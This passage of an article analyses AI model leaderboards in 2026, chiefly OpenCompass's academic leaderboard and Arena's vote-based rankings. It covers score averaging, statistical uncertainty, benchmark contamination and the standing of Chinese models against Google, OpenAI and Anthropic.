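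Claims like these have since become routine. Lei Jing (2026), in *大模型榜单，能不能信？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet AIX财经, describes a good leaderboard result as a standard part of any model launch. One of Lei's examples is Step 3.7 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, which came first for output speed on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026. Output speed does not indicate whether a model's answers are right.

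Companies can also prepare for a test without seeing its questions. Li Yan, a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Lei that some developers work out which skills a test requires and generate similar exercises for training. OpenCompass keeps its questions private, but this is little protection because it publishes the abilities it tests and sample questions. The practice isn't always harmful, since a model trained on mock mathematics exams has still improved if its gains carry over to problems that don't look like the exam.

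## The academic leaderboard of 2026

OpenCompass's academic leaderboard is easier to check than the in-house one because its questions are public. The platform's technical paper, *OpenCompass*, includes one version of it, with scores for 52 models on six tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, as it did on the in-house leaderboard in January, and seven of the top ten models were Chinese.

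### The six tests

- IFEval gives models instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions by experts in dozens of subjects. OpenCompass uses only the questions without images.
- GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a graduate student. (The paper wrongly describes GPQA as a test of general knowledge that includes history and literature.)
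- AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students.
- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options, in subjects from law to engineering.
- LiveCodeBench v6 has problems from programming contests, and a program runs the model's code to see whether it works.

OpenCompass uses one of its own judge models, CompassVerifier-32B, in scoring the tests. Because the questions have definite answers, a judge model's preferences affect the results much less than when it compares two pieces of writing.

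### The results

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GLM-5 | GPT-5 (high) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 92.79 | 93.16 | 94.64 | 91.68 | 93.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.98 | 28.13 | 28.51 | 28.55 | 28.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.54 | 85.35 | 86.36 | 86.74 | 88.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.44 | 95.83 | 94.06 | 96.04 | 91.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.31 | 85.23 | 86.21 | 85.45 | 86.20 |
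| LiveCodeBench v6 | 82.86 | 86.19 | 83.24 | 80.86 | 80.57 |
| Average | 81.32 | 78.98 | 78.84 | 78.22 | 78.22 |

The next four places also went to Chinese models, including StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro was tenth. The best Qwen model was 17th, with 71.84, but that is a poor guide to where Alibaba stood because the table leaves out Qwen3-Max, the closed model that had made the in-house top ten in January.

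The average is an unweighted mean of the six test scores. Gemini's scores add up to 487.92, and a sixth of that is 81.32. Each test counts equally, however many questions it has, so one of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 affects the average about 400 times as much as one MMLU-Pro question.

### How firm the order is

Gemini stays first whichever test is left out, but its lead depends heavily on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the six. That test accounts for 1.64 of the 2.34 points between Gemini and GLM-5, and without it the gap would be 0.84. The other four models, including GPT-5 and the best Chinese models, scored almost the same on it, between 28.13 and 28.64, far behind Gemini.

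GLM-5's second place is much less secure. Of the five leaders, it has the lowest score on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and it makes up for this in programming and mathematics. Without LiveCodeBench it would drop from second to fifth:

| Model | Average without LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.01 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 77.96 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 77.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 77.69 |
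| GLM-5 | 77.54 |

Leaving out AIME instead would also put GPT-5 ahead of GLM-5, by 75.79 to 75.61.

Chance also affects the scores. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for each test, but readers can infer it from the percentages. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Gemini's 91.54% can't come from a single run, because 181 correct answers would be 91.41% and 182 would be 91.92%. It fits four runs, with 725 correct answers out of 792.

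The same reasoning suggests that OpenCompass ran AIME 32 times, but ran IFEval's 541 prompts and 2,154 questions from Humanity's Last Exam only once. The LiveCodeBench scores fit a total of 1,050 answers, which could mean 175 problems tried six times each or 350 tried three times each.

If all these answers were independent, the typical error in a leading model's average would be about 0.4 points, and the typical error in the gap between two such models about 0.55. Two equally good models would then often finish half a point apart. This estimate is rough because giving every model the same questions cancels out some of the random variation, while running AIME 32 times still tests only 30 problems.

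GLM-5 scored 0.14 points higher than GPT-5. If GLM-5 had failed five more of the 541 IFEval prompts, it would have come third. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Kimi-K2.5 are tied, since their six scores add up to the same total. Gemini's lead is more than four times the typical error, so the table supports ranking Gemini first and treating the next four models as roughly level.

### The missing models

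The only Claude model in the table is Claude Sonnet 4, which came 35th with 61.82. Anthropic released it in May 2025 and also makes larger Opus models, so the table can't be used to compare Anthropic's best models with China's. OpenCompass evidently had access to a stronger Claude, because it had included the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 in January's in-house ranking. An earlier version of the academic leaderboard had two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

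It is also unfair to OpenAI, though less so. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, although OpenCompass had already tested GPT-5.2 for the January ranking. Zhipu's entry, however, had been updated from GLM-4.7 in that ranking to the newer GLM-5. The near-tie between GLM-5 and GPT-5 therefore shows only that a Chinese company had caught up with an OpenAI model about half a year old.

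The table has nine models from OpenAI, three from Google and one from Meta. It has no xAI, InternLM or Baichuan models. Since InternLM is absent, the Shanghai AI Laboratory at least wasn't ranking its own model against competitors here.

The paper doesn't date the table, but the table is probably from between late January and late April 2026. It includes GLM-5, so it came after the January ranking. Its newest DeepSeek models are versions of V3.2. OpenCompass adds new models promptly, so the table probably predates DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was released on 24 April according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

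Even its newest models are now more than seven months old. OpenCompass regularly removes older models, so many of the 52 are probably no longer on the live leaderboard. OpenCompass doesn't list their replacements in its news log.

Scores have also risen. Upstage, a South Korean AI company, reports in its model card *Solar Open2 250B* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models, scored 92.3 on LiveCodeBench v6. That is 6 points above the best score in OpenCompass's table, although some of the difference may come from how each group ran the test.

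### Contamination

Most of the leading models are newer than the questions they answered, so they may have seen the answers in training. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, and solutions were soon online. LiveCodeBench is designed to avoid this problem by collecting new contest problems with their dates, so that testers can choose ones published after a model's training ended. The OpenCompass paper calls LiveCodeBench free of contamination, but the newest problems in version 6 are from spring 2025, so they guard against contamination much better for older models than for GLM-5.

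The GPQA Diamond score of ERNIE-4.5-300B, an open-weight model from Baidu, looks suspicious. The model scored 82.95, less than 4 points behind GPT-5, but only 32.60 on AIME, and its 3.81 on Humanity's Last Exam was the lowest of all 52 models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which have averages similar to ERNIE's, scored 67 and 68 on GPQA Diamond.

Contaminated training data or a fault in the test run could produce this pattern, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which did. A GPQA score of 68 would have lowered the Baidu model's average by about 2.5 points.

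Training on similar prompts can also inflate a score. JT-Think, from the telecoms company China Mobile, shares the top IFEval score with GPT-5, although its average is almost 12 points lower. IFEval uses a limited set of instruction types, so similar training prompts are easy to generate. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at following instructions, although JT-Think may be.

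Newer questions help with both problems. OpenCompass now supports the 2026 AIME and HMMT mathematics contests, as well as IFBench, which has different instructions from IFEval. If two models both scored 95 on AIME 2025, but one scored 94 on AIME 2026 and the other 80, the larger drop would suggest that the second model had memorised the old problems or trained too narrowly on them, because a harder paper should have lowered both scores.

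New questions don't stay useful for long, though. Upstage reports a score of 94.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HMMT's February 2026 problems, which leaves little room to separate better models. Four models in OpenCompass's table, all of them Chinese, already score above 95 on AIME 2025. OpenCompass retires tests when scores reach about this level. An earlier version of the ranking, the *CompassAcademic Leaderboard*, included the reasoning test BBH, the mathematics test MATH-500 and the programming test HumanEval, none of which is among the current six tests.

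### Exam scores and votes

The website Arena has more recent rankings. Its users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system in chess.

Many models from OpenCompass's table were still on Arena (2026) on 22 November, when it ranked 427 models on text:

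| Model | Academic leaderboard, early 2026 | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 24th |
| GLM-5 | 2nd | 73rd |
| GPT-5 (high) | 3rd | 113th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10th | 95th |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14th | 227th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 35th | 169th |
| GPT-4.1 | 47th | 152nd |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52nd | 211th |

The top three are in the same order on both lists, but the rankings below them differ widely. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 27B came last on the exams, 31 points behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Arena's voters ranked it 16 places higher.

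The two models differ most in mathematics, where gpt-oss-120b scored 93.44 on AIME and Gemma scored 22.40. Few people ask chatbots contest problems, and fewer can tell which of two long proofs is wrong. On an everyday question both models may be right, so people vote for the answer that is clearer or more pleasant to read, which exams don't measure. Correctness may count for too little in these votes.

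Arena adjusts its ratings for style to limit the effect of presentation. It has also found biases unrelated to the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two in battles that begin partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates and corrects for both effects.

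Individual ranks on Arena are also less precise than they look. In June 2026 Moonshot AI's best model ranked 31st with a rating of 1,462, plus or minus 5 points. Its true rank could have been anywhere from 23rd to 43rd.

### Where Chinese models stood in late 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in November with 1,527 points, and no Chinese model was in the top 15. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points and the model in 15th place had 1,493, so the best Chinese model was between 34 and 46 points behind the leader. If Arena's points work like Elo points, the chance that a model with a lead of *d* points wins a vote is:

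1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a lead of 34 to 46 points, the higher-rated model's answer would be preferred between 55% and 57% of the time. Users would still prefer the best Chinese model's answer more than four times in ten.

The gap was smaller for software questions. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's ranking for these with 1,549 points, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro placed 13th with 1,529 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 14th with 1,528, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 1,527. Gemini's lead would give it about 53% of the votes against either Chinese model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.76 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), compared with $8 for Gemini.

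Chinese models had been closer to the top in the summer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see, and was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released new models between July and November.

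Test-based rankings also differ from each other. HKU Business School tested more than 30 Chinese and American models released up to August 2025 and found the American ones ahead overall in advanced reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially well on olympiad problems. But LLMEval's *Leaderboard*, which covers 13 academic disciplines, ranks ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro first and DeepSeek-R1 just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In OpenCompass's table, the May 2025 version of R1 is more than 5 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

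The same thing happened with the newer models. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, it ranked fifth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Kimi K3 ranked higher, so two of the top five models were Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Models* gives a much less favourable picture. The top ten models on its index, which covers releases up to early September, all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Unless Epoch AI hadn't yet scored Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, the difference must come largely from which tests each index uses and how it combines them. Google also has no model in Epoch AI's top ten, although it took the first three places on Arena in November.
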